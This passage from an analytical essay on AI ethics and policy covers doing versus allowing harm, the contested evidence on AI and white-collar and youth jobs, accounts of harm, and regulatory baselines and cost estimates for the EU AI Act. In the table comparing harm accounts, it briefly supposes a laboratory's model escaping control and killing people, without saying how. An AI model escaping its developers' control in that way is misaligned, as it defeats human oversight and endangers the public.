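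McMahan examines when withdrawing aid counts as killing and when it counts as letting someone die. In one example, someone leaps from a burning building and a firefighter places a net underneath. If an enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, it is more natural to say that he lets the jumper die. McMahan concludes that it matters who provided the aid, whether it was already working, and whether it needed further effort from the person who withdrew it.

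Woollard holds that people do harm when their behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it and not merely a background condition. When someone removes a barrier that protected a victim, whether they do harm or merely allow it depends largely on whether the barrier belonged to the victim or to the person who removes it. What counts as background depends partly on what people can normally presuppose. The review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) argues that, because of this, her account can't explain some clear cases of doing harm.

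The four accounts can be applied to a laboratory whose model escapes control and kills people, a government whose ban prevents a cure, and a government that does nothing while the laboratory trains its model:

| Account | The laboratory | The government that bans | The government that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Does harm | Allows harm, because the disease was already under way | Allows harm |
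| Quinn | Does harm | Probably does harm, because a ban is an action | Allows harm, unless it wants the training to continue |
| McMahan | Does harm | Unclear, because the aid is someone else's but not yet working | Allows harm |
| Woollard | Does harm | Depends on who has a claim to the cure | Allows harm, unless people can normally count on its protection |

All four accounts agree that when the model itself escapes, the laboratory has started the fatal sequence. It would be less directly involved if a terrorist misused the model. The laboratory can't easily excuse this harm by pointing to the cures the model also produces. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. A surgeon, by contrast, may cut into a patient because the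 patient takes the risk, gets the benefit and has agreed to both.

The accounts disagree most about the ban. A patient has a strong claim to medicine in their own cupboard, but a weak claim to medicine that an AI model might discover if a company were allowed to train the model. McMahan's enemy removes a net that is already in place, whereas a government that bans training is like someone who stops others from making a net. That still seems worse than neglecting to make one, because the government interferes with people who were willing to help.

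Government inaction is also harder to defend than it might appear. If officials leave AI companies alone because they want the products, or want to stay ahead of China, they resemble Quinn's driver, who doesn't brake because he wants the train to arrive. The comparison is imperfect because companies, unlike trains, make their own decisions.

### Whether slowing AI is a form of murder

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology. He wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023) and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

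"Any deceleration" covers very different kinds of conduct. A company that delays its own model is withholding its own aid, as is an investor who declines to fund one. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Woollard observes that she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody is entitled to make her justify not running it. By Andreessen's standard, an investor who turned down a promising medical AI start-up would be a murderer, and venture capitalists turn down most of the companies that approach them.

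Andreessen's claim is more plausible when a government blocks someone else's aid. Customs officers who kept a lorry full of proven vaccines out of a village during an epidemic might be about as blameworthy as killers, especially if they had no reason for stopping it. Even then, murder normally requires an intention to kill or an extreme indifference to life. And if the officers had good reason to think a bomb was hidden among the vaccines, stopping the lorry would protect the village. Another Fortune article raised a similar objection, pointing to the lives that AI could end.

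On Bostrom's figures, some delay could save lives. In his example where the best wait is eight months, about 41 million people would die during the wait at the current death rate. But the wait lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by 1.4 percentage points, which saves more than 110 million lives on average in a world of 8.2 billion people. Under Andreessen's rule, this delay would count as mass murder, even though delaying leaves more people alive on average than launching at once.

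People who block a technology that might save lives still bear some responsibility for the deaths that follow, and they need a good reason for blocking it. A serious risk of catastrophe is a good reason, but protecting an established industry from competition probably isn't.

### Whether governments can merely allow harm

Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading when applied to governments. They discussed studies that appeared to show that executions deter murders. If the studies were right, they argued, a state that refused to execute murderers would be leaving innocent people to die and couldn't excuse itself by saying it had killed nobody. The studies were weak, but the moral argument doesn't depend on them.

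Sunstein and Vermeule see governments as a special kind of moral agent. A private person can stay out of other people's affairs, but a government always has some set of policies, and each set permits some conduct and forbids the rest. The two also argue that people don't take "statistical lives" seriously enough, meaning the lives of people who will die but can't be identified in advance. Patients who would miss a future cure and victims of a future AI disaster are both statistical lives.

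Woollard's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives some support to their view of governments. She thinks people may allow some harm because their bodies and time wouldn't really be their own if everyone in need had a claim on them. A government has no body or private life to protect, and it holds its money on behalf of the public. It can still decline to help when its resources are limited, but it has less right than a private person to treat a problem as none of its business.

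If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, a government is responsible for the harm done by dangerous models it lets companies train, and also for deaths from diseases that AI would have cured if the government hadn't banned those models. It therefore has to compare the likely results of allowing the models with those of banning them.

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replies that a government's special duties would not make the murders it fails to deter morally equal to executions. An execution is a deliberate killing, which she regards as a distinctive wrong. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply, warns that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify any state injustice expected to prevent more injustice than it caused.

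Steiker's objection has less force for AI policy than for executions. A government that bans training doesn't intend for patients to die, and one that permits it doesn't intend a catastrophe, so neither kills deliberately. The other objection remains serious, because a government might use the promise of fewer deaths to justify enforcing a ban with oppressive surveillance or exposing people to a risk they had rejected.

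It might therefore be wrong for a laboratory to launch a superintelligence on its own authority, but right for a government to permit the launch after comparing the same risks. But the permission would have to count as consent on behalf of everyone exposed to those risks, and a national government can plausibly consent only for its own citizens. The American government, for example, could not accept a risk of extinction on behalf of people in Brazil or India.

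## Missing white-collar jobs and what it means for AI to harm someone

AI may already be eliminating jobs, even though nobody has launched a superintelligence yet. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that supports retraining, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They also found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report both white-collar figures in *1m+ missing jobs* and write that AI may be to blame. The 1.5 million figure is about twice the other because it compares employment with the pre-pandemic trend rather than the April 2023 level. Neither figure compares employment with what it would have been without AI.

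### Two counts of the same shortfall

Employers had about 31.9 million white-collar workers at the time of the report, which implies about 32.6 million in April 2023. A line that continues the growth of 2005 to 2019 reaches about 33.4 million. The two calculations, in millions, are:

32.6 − 31.9 = 0.7

33.4 − 31.9 = 1.5

The 0.8 million jobs that separate the two figures never existed. Even the other 0.7 million may have disappeared without employers dismissing anyone, because a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. The researchers think this is what happened and describe the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place".

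Both baselines are debatable. April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom, and if companies had hired more people than they needed, part of the fall since then is a correction. The trend line depends on the years used to draw it. If it had risen 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019, the shortfall would be about 230,000 smaller.

To find out how much AI contributed, one would need to know how many white-collar jobs there would be today if the pandemic, the rise in interest rates and everything else had happened but generative AI had not. Call that number W. The shortfall then has two parts:

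33.4 − 31.9 = (33.4 − W) + (W − 31.9)

The first bracket is the effect of everything except AI, and the second is the effect of AI. If W is 32.4 million, AI has reduced the number of jobs by half a million. If W is 31.5 million, AI has added 400,000 jobs, and the shortfall would have been larger without it. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap, but the headline figures don't show how much.

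Their data on job postings are more informative about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026. In the broader economy, that share hardly changed. Anyone who attributes the decline to interest rates would have to explain why rates hurt beginners more in those industries.

### Young workers compared with their peers

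The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used other workers as their baseline. They took monthly ADP payroll records for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to AI, then followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

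Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs in 2022 there were 89 in 2026, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The gap is therefore:

1 − 89/110 = 0.19

So the widely quoted 19 per cent combines jobs that disappeared with job growth that did not happen. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13 and then 16 per cent, but they used a different method, which adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so the increase to 19 per cent is not evidence of a rapid deterioration. By the present method, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025.

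A comparison group removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared young workers with older workers in the same occupations, who showed no similar gap. This is evidence against the exposed occupations simply being in decline. The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs also fell. It was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

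But exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in ways besides exposure, such as employing more graduates. In a related comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points, while adjusting for interest rates barely changed it. Young graduates may be struggling for a reason unrelated to AI. Or AI may be doing the tasks that graduates used to start their careers with, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although the gap had roughly returned to normal by then.

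AI may also affect the comparison group. Suppose that without AI, 100 young people would work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and that AI leads ten of the first group to take other jobs instead. Exposed jobs now employ 90 people and other jobs 110, a gap of 18 per cent, though everyone still has a job and exposed employment has fallen by only 10 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between groups, but graduates who take their first job in a less exposed occupation don't count as switching. In their data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent.

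The method could also miss a real loss, because the gap would be zero if AI reduced hiring equally in every occupation. The economists describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They found no sign of widespread displacement, since employment across all ages grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 per cent overall. White-collar jobs could still have fallen nationally, because the sample contains only firms that survived throughout the period, and such firms tend to grow faster.

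Statistics Canada looked for similar effects and mostly didn't find them. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes the agency's October study, which compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI might replace people. If the rate in the vulnerable jobs had fallen by the same proportion as in the less exposed ones, it would have dropped to about 2.6 per cent. By the reasoning that produces a 19 per cent loss in the United States, the hiring rate for young Canadians in vulnerable jobs was 14 per cent higher than expected.

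That is weak evidence that AI helped them. More likely, jobs with little exposure to AI were a poor baseline because the country was also dealing with American tariffs and abrupt changes in immigration. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said these made it hard to isolate AI's effect. The starting date also matters. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT.

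The Canadian and American results may conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 15 to 29 are a much broader group than those aged 22 to 25, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a small, statistically uncertain difference among people aged 26 to 30. A broad age band could therefore hide a problem among recent graduates. An earlier study for the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found similar job growth up to December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. But the number of coders under 30 had stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 had grown, which resembles the American pattern. Together, the studies make it plausible that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, but they don't provide a trustworthy estimate of how many.

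### Three accounts of harm

Suppose economists did know what each person would have earned without AI. People could still disagree about whom AI had harmed. Philosophers have three main accounts of what harming someone involves:

- On the counterfactual account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- On the historical account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they were before.
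- On non-comparative accounts, it harms them if it causes them to be in a condition that is bad in itself, such as pain or disability, whatever the alternative was.

Consider a worker who earned $50,000 before AI, earns $52,000 now and would have earned $55,000 if nobody had developed it. The worker is $2,000 better off than before and $3,000 worse off than without AI. Earning $52,000 is not a bad condition in itself, so only on the counterfactual account has AI harmed this worker. Other people's circumstances give different results:

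| Person | Before AI | Now | Without AI | Historical account | Counterfactual account | Non-comparative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker whose pay rose slowly | $50,000 | $52,000 | $55,000 | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Worker in a declining trade that AI partly rescued | $50,000 | $48,000 | $45,000 | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Graduate who can't find a first job | $0 | $0 | $40,000 | No harm | Harm | Harm, if being out of work is bad enough in itself |

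The graduate's case matters most, because the American evidence is about people whom employers didn't hire. Under the historical account, they weren't harmed, because they had no job to lose. The second worker's fall in pay does count as harm from AI, even though AI made the fall smaller. These are serious defects, although "worse off than before" is by far the easiest comparison to measure. The fall of 700,000 jobs since April 2023 is a historical comparison. The 1.5 million figure compares the present with an extended trend line, not with a world that lacked only AI, so it isn't a counterfactual comparison, though it may look like one.

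Non-comparative accounts grew out of cases where being better off overall doesn't seem to cancel a harm. In a 1999 article on wrongful life, Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane as gifts to the people below. One cube breaks a man's arm. He may be glad of the gold, but Shiffrin thinks the donor harmed him. She connects harm with conditions that cut people off from the life they want to lead. Elizabeth Harman similarly argued in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) that causing pain, early death or bodily damage harms someone even when the alternative would have been no better for them.

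On either view, when an AI system injures someone, cheaper medicine hasn't already made up for the injury. Both views are less helpful about work. Long unemployment might count as a bad condition, but unusually slow pay growth wouldn't, even if it cost a worker hundreds of thousands of dollars over a career. Both views also need a standard for what counts as bad, so instead of comparing someone's condition with another person's forecast, they use a fixed threshold, which people can also dispute.

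### If someone else would have built it

The counterfactual account depends on which alternative one imagines. The first worker would have earned $55,000 if nobody had developed AI. But if only the worker's own employer had refused to use it, competitors might have taken the firm's customers, and the worker might now earn $45,000. Compared with that outcome, the employer's decision to adopt AI left the worker $7,000 better off. The same might be true of every employer in the industry and its workers.

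The competitors are a backup cause, meaning they would have brought about the same harm if the actual cause had not. Derek Parfit discussed two cases with backup causes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the first, two people shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. In the second, X tricks him into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Y spares him a worse death, and X's poison makes no difference because Y would have killed him anyway. On a simple counterfactual account of harm, nobody has harmed him in either case.

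AI laboratories can use the same reasoning. Anthropic has long explained its strategy by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among those at the frontier. A blunter version is that a laboratory does no harm by building a dangerous system because a rival would build the same system anyway. Suppose laboratories A and B both build a system that reduces the first worker's pay, and either one alone would have had the same effect. Without A, the worker would still earn $52,000, so by this reasoning A has cost the worker nothing. The same is true of B. But without both, the worker would earn $55,000, so together they have cost the worker $3,000.

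Parfit answers that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group responsible is the smallest group such that, if all its members had acted differently, the victim would not have suffered. It must be the smallest because otherwise any bystander could be added. In the first shooting case the group is both gunmen, and in the example it is both laboratories.

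Courts have reached a similar result in cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that joined another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, since otherwise two careless people could each escape liability by blaming the other. But it suggested that the result might be different if the other fire had started naturally. Parfit's reply has the same limit. If a recession would have eliminated the worker's job anyway, there is no second wrongdoer alongside the laboratory, because nobody chooses a recession.

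The reply is also less convincing when the rival never builds anything. If A finishes first and B therefore abandons its project, B was ready to act but did nothing that hurt the worker, so it is odd to say that A and B harmed the worker together. Harman's account handles this case better, because it depends on what an act caused and not on what would have happened without it. A gunman who kills someone has caused the death even if a second gunman was waiting to kill the same person. But on that account, the worker who earns $52,000 has suffered no harm.

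To rely on any of this, a laboratory would have to show that the rival would build the same system. If there is an 80 per cent chance of that, the laboratory still costs the first worker an expected $600 a year, a fifth of $3,000. For ten million such workers, that is $6 billion a year. The laboratory would also have to show that the rival's system would be equally dangerous and arrive just as soon. If the rival would have taken a year longer, the laboratory has brought the loss forward by a year, and with a more dangerous system it has also taken away a year in which people could have prepared.

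Laboratories may also continue because their rivals do. In Parfit's third case, X has again poisoned him, but Y can save another person's life by an act that will, as a side effect, kill Parfit painlessly at once. Y does it only because Parfit is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and X alone is to blame, because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. A laboratory could claim to be in Y's position if it builds a safer system only because a rival is about to release a worse one, but not if it would have built the system whatever its rivals did.

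But if each of two laboratories would stop as soon as the other did, neither can say that the other would have built the system anyway. Each could have prevented the harm by stopping, provided the other noticed and believed it. On the simple counterfactual account, each has therefore individually harmed people. The claim that a rival will continue regardless is only as strong as the evidence that someone has seriously tried to arrange a joint stop.

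### Measuring from what people are entitled to

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley argued that no account of harm does everything philosophers want from the concept, and that they would do better without it. One of his objections to the counterfactual account is backup causes, and another is that it treats a failure to benefit someone as a harm. For example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed him, which seems wrong. An employer who planned to give staff a $3,000 raise but spent the money on AI software is in much the same position as Batman.

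Following Bradley's advice, we could report that the first worker earns $2,000 more than before and $3,000 less than they would without AI, and leave out the word "harm". This would remove much of the confusion from the employment debate. Those figures could be enough for a government comparing policies by their results. But many laws and moral rules forbid harming people, or make those who harm them pay, and anyone applying such a rule has to know what counts as harm. Bradley would presumably answer that the rules should name the particular things they forbid.

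One way to do that is with a moral baseline, which compares how people fare with what they are entitled to. Robert Nozick needed one to tell threats from offers in the case of a slave whose owner beats him every day. The owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the expected course of events, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, which is not to be beaten at all.

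A trajectory baseline has the same weakness, because it includes whatever companies are likely to do, whether or not they have a right to do it. Suppose a laboratory is about to expose the public to a serious risk without consent and argues that a rival would do the same. If the public is entitled not to face that risk, the rival would be violating the same entitlement, and its willingness to do so can't make the laboratory's conduct acceptable. If the public has no such entitlement, the laboratory doesn't need the excuse. The rival's plans therefore don't settle whether the laboratory may build the system, though they can still matter to someone who must choose the less bad of two systems, as in Parfit's third case.

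A moral baseline therefore handles backup causes better than the simple counterfactual account does. It is much less decisive about jobs, because people disagree about what workers are entitled to. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose out in fair competition have no right to protection from the disappointment, although they can object to fraud or force. On his view, the first worker has no claim to the missing $3,000 merely because software can now do some of the work. The worker might have a claim if a company had broken a contract, or had trained the software on the worker's own writing without a right to use it. Someone who thinks workers should share in the gains from AI would start from a higher baseline and have to defend it on grounds other than harm. Otherwise the argument would be circular, because it would use entitlements to define harm while using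 harm to justify the entitlements.

The choice also affects what a government should do about the missing jobs. If people are entitled to a certain income, the government can send them money. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, thinks governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments, and wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. By his standard, a graduate with a generous allowance but no prospect of a job would still lack something important.

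RAISE US is trying to get people into work through training. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that it began with more than $500 million. That is only about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs. But a graduate can benefit from such a scheme without proving that AI was the reason no employer called back, or identifying which laboratory's model was responsible.

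## Official estimates of what AI rules cost

Economists who want to know how many jobs AI has eliminated have to estimate what employment would be without it. Officials who propose a rule for AI similarly have to predict what would happen without the rule. They publish an impact assessment, in which they measure the rule's costs and benefits against that prediction. If they expect companies to take most of the required precautions anyway, they will estimate a lower cost for the rule, but also less added protection.

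### The world without the rule

American federal agencies follow Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 text defines the baseline as the "best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". This is a trajectory baseline, because agencies have to forecast the world without the rule, though that world may resemble the present. The forecast should include the future effects of existing laws.

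The 2003 text also warns that agencies will overstate both the benefits and the costs of a rule if they assume that technology will stay the same when it is likely to change. For instance, carmakers might fit better brakes without a law, so a law requiring them would cost less and prevent fewer accidents than it seems to. This warning applies to technologies that get safer without regulation. If a technology is becoming more dangerous, assuming that it will stay the same makes a safety rule look less useful than it is.

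OMB's revised *Circular No. A-4* (2023) said that if a harm is likely to become more severe, agencies should use a baseline in which it does. This can raise the estimated benefits, the estimated costs or both. Agencies should also consider how markets will develop, how many businesses the rule will cover and how well those businesses obey other rules. The baseline should include other policies that are reasonably certain to take effect first, but not policy changes that the new rule would itself cause. For example, if a federal AI rule would lead California to repeal a similar law, the baseline should not include the repeal.

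On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and restore the 2003 version (Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). OMB did so on 12 February, and its list of memoranda showed no later change to the circular by July 2026. Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 text still provides useful guidance but could have been improved.

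The withdrawal changed little about baselines, because both versions define the baseline as a forecast. It had more effect on how agencies value harms in the distant future. Under the 2003 version, agencies should discount future benefits and costs at 3 and 7 per cent a year, while the 2023 version normally used 2 per cent. Preventing $100 million of damage 30 years from now is worth about $55 million today at 2 per cent and about $13 million at 7 per cent.

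Agencies haven't always followed the instructions well. The Mercatus Center, Adam Thierer's former employer, graded the baselines in 72 assessments from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 2.4. Four assessments scored 0 because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored 1 because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, gives its officials similar instructions in its Better Regulation guidelines. They compare each option with a scenario in which EU policy doesn't change but everything else can, including markets, technology and national laws. When they calculate paperwork costs, they subtract "business-as-usual" costs, meaning what companies would spend on the same activity if the law didn't require it.

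The European Commission's *Better regulation* page still lists the guidelines of 3 November 2021 as current, alongside a more detailed toolbox of 1 December 2025. In April 2026 the Commission published a plan for simpler rules, which it intends to work into both documents gradually. *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, described the revision as still under way in October.

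### Two invented rules

Suppose a rule requires AI companies to do safety testing that costs €100 million a year. Without the rule, they would still do 60 per cent of this testing to satisfy customers and insurers, so the rule adds only €40 million in costs. If all the testing together prevents €150 million of damage, and each part is equally useful, the rule adds €60 million in benefits.

The net figures are fairly easy to calculate, but people can get almost any answer they like by mixing them with the gross ones:

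| Comparison | Cost (€ million) | Benefit (€ million) | Difference (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the testing | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Only the testing that the rule adds | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Added cost against the benefit of all testing | 40 | 150 | +110 |
| Cost of all testing against the added benefit | 100 | 60 | −40 |

Only the second line measures the effect of the rule. The third and fourth each compare a cost and a benefit from different baselines, which OMB ruled out in 2023, though a supporter might prefer the third and an opponent the fourth. The ratio of benefits to costs is 1.5 in both of the first two lines, so it wouldn't show the difference between them.

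Assuming that each part of the testing is equally useful probably makes the rule look better than it is, because companies that test voluntarily are likely to start with the tests that find the most faults for the least money. If the voluntary 60 per cent already prevents €120 million of the damage, the rule costs €40 million and prevents only another €30 million.

The second example concerns a risk that changes. A rule halves the yearly chance of a serious accident. If the chance would have stayed at 1 per cent without the rule, the rule removes 0.5 percentage points. If it would have risen to 5 per cent, the rule removes 2.5 points, five times as much. At a net cost of €40 million a year, the rule is worth having in the first case only if an accident would do more than €8 billion of damage:

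40 million / 0.005 = 8 billion

If the risk is rising, €1.6 billion of damage is enough to justify the rule, so an accident that did €3 billion of damage would justify it in that case but not if the risk were steady.

Changing the reference point doesn't affect how options rank by expected value. But a regulatory baseline is itself one of the options, that of doing nothing, so a mistaken forecast gives that option the wrong value, and the error doesn't cancel out when the options are compared.

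In AI, nobody knows whether the risk will stay at 1 per cent or rise to 5. Models are becoming more capable, which probably raises it, but developers are also learning to control them. An assessment could reasonably show results for both figures and for a falling risk. This would make it harder for officials to pick the forecast that favours the rule they want. If voluntary testing is the reason the risk stays at 1 per cent, though, that forecast already includes the effect of testing, and officials would have to avoid counting it again.

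### The 2021 assessment of the EU AI Act

The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in April 2021, together with the proposed law. The Act concentrates on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under the no-action option, the EU would have had no general law on AI but would have gone on updating its rules on machinery and product safety. The Commission compared this with five other options:

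- a voluntary label for developers who chose to meet certain requirements
- separate rules for particular sectors or uses
- binding requirements for high-risk systems in every sector
- the same binding requirements, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems
- binding requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk.

The Commission chose the fourth. It estimated that by 2025 a developer would pay about €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth around €170,000, meet the requirements. Checking compliance might cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A company or public body using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where appropriate. Together these come to between €14,000 and €22,500 in the first year, or 8 to 13 per cent of the system's value, so quoting only the lowest of these figures greatly understates the Commission's estimate.

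The no-action option included national AI rules, since the Commission expected member states to pass their own if the EU didn't, and some were already considering it. Compared with that option, the Act could save money for a company that sells in several countries. Suppose that meeting the EU's requirements costs €6,500 per system, and that meeting each country's separate requirements would cost half as much. A company selling one system in five countries would have paid €16,250 without the Act, so the Act saves it €9,750. A company selling only in a country that would never have regulated AI pays the full €6,500 because of the Act.

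Supporters of the American ban on state AI laws made the same kind of forecast when they warned of a patchwork of differing laws. Both forecasts were plausible, and both helped the side that wanted a single rule.

The Commission was less successful at forecasting the technology. In April 2021 it was thinking mainly of systems built for one purpose, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 19 months later. Parliament and the member states then added duties for general-purpose models, which the original assessment hadn't costed. The assessment also gave figures for 2025, but the requirements for high-risk systems didn't yet apply to anyone that year.

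### The 31 billion euro estimate

In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, published a far higher estimate. He calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. He wrote that it would cost businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

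Mueller took his figures from a study that the Commission had ordered. The study put the cost of meeting all the requirements at about €29,300 for a system worth €170,000, or 17 per cent of its value. In September Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels replied that he had misread it. They had helped to write the study, so they knew what the figures meant but also had an interest in defending them.

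They objected that Mueller had applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI, although the requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. They also pointed out that 17 per cent was the cost for a company that did none of the required work already. Most companies would at least keep some records and test whether their product worked.

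As a rough calculation, if 10 per cent of systems are high-risk, Mueller's €10.9 billion a year falls to about €1.1 billion. Replacing €29,300 per system with the Commission's €6,500 reduces it further, to about €240 million, which is within the Commission's own estimate of €100 million to €500 million for 2025. The number of systems the law would cover therefore explains more of the gap (a factor of ten) than the cost per system (a factor of about four and a half).

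Not all of that second factor concerns what companies would have done without the law. The €29,300 included nearly €7,800 for human oversight, which the Commission counted separately as a cost to users. Without it, the developer's cost is about €21,500. If the rest of the gap consists of work that developers would have done anyway, the Commission was assuming that they would do about 70 per cent of it:

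(21,500 − 6,500) / 21,500 = 0.70

This is a large assumption about a young industry. In 2021 few companies had to document their training data or explain a system's limits to customers, and the practices they reported may not have matched what the law would require.

The assumption also affects the case for the Act. The Commission justified the Act partly by arguing that existing practice left people's safety and rights unprotected. If developers already did 70 per cent of the work, the law would add correspondingly less protection. OMB warned in 2023 that officials who promise large effects in a rule's introduction but find small ones in its analysis may be using two different baselines. The Commission didn't put a monetary value on the Act's benefits, so readers couldn't see whether it had reduced them along with the costs.

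Both claims can be true if companies differ. Suppose 70 per cent of developers already do everything the law requires and 30 per cent do nothing. The average added cost is then only 30 per cent of the gross cost, but each careless developer pays the full cost, and the law makes a real difference to people who use those developers' products.

That helps explain another of Mueller's figures, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small company with one high-risk system. Most of it was for a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking how a company designs and tests its products. The study estimated that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The CEPS researchers answered that many companies already have one, as makers of medical devices must. But a start-up that writes hiring software may well not, so Mueller's figure is a reasonable warning about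 that kind of company, though a poor guide to the average.

The estimate of how many systems the law covers has also become less certain. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, examined 106 systems. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk, 42 per cent as low-risk and 40 per cent as unclear. If every unclear system counted as high-risk, the share would be 58 per cent, and the rough figure of €240 million a year would rise to about €1.4 billion. The sample wasn't representative of European AI, but the result suggests the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent may have been too low.

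### Delaying the Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying both as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The requirements would start once technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

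In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to make those latest dates fixed. Stand-alone systems got 16 extra months and AI in products got 12. The negotiators also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, so the deal added a restriction as well as delaying others.

In 2021 the no-action option was a Europe without the Act, but by 2025 it was one in which the Act took effect on schedule. Compared with that later baseline, a delay saves companies money and takes away protection that people would otherwise have had. Under OMB's 2023 instructions, American agencies were likewise to measure the delay of a recent regulation against the regulation as originally issued.

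The Commission estimated that the whole digital package, which also changed rules on data and cybersecurity, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It didn't prepare a full impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as targeted and technical, and the accompanying staff paper didn't quantify the protection people would lose during the delay. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026) describes the aim of such packages as simplifying the law "while also protecting" the EU's economic, social and environmental goals. Without an estimate of the lost protection, it is hard to tell whether the delay achieves that aim.

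Even the savings are easy to overstate. A 16-month delay avoids 16 months of a recurring cost, but it only postpones a one-off cost. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, paying €100 for a product redesign 16 months later saves only about €4. A company that had already redesigned its product to meet the original deadline saves nothing on the redesign. The 2023 circular told agencies to separate such unrecoverable costs from the rest.

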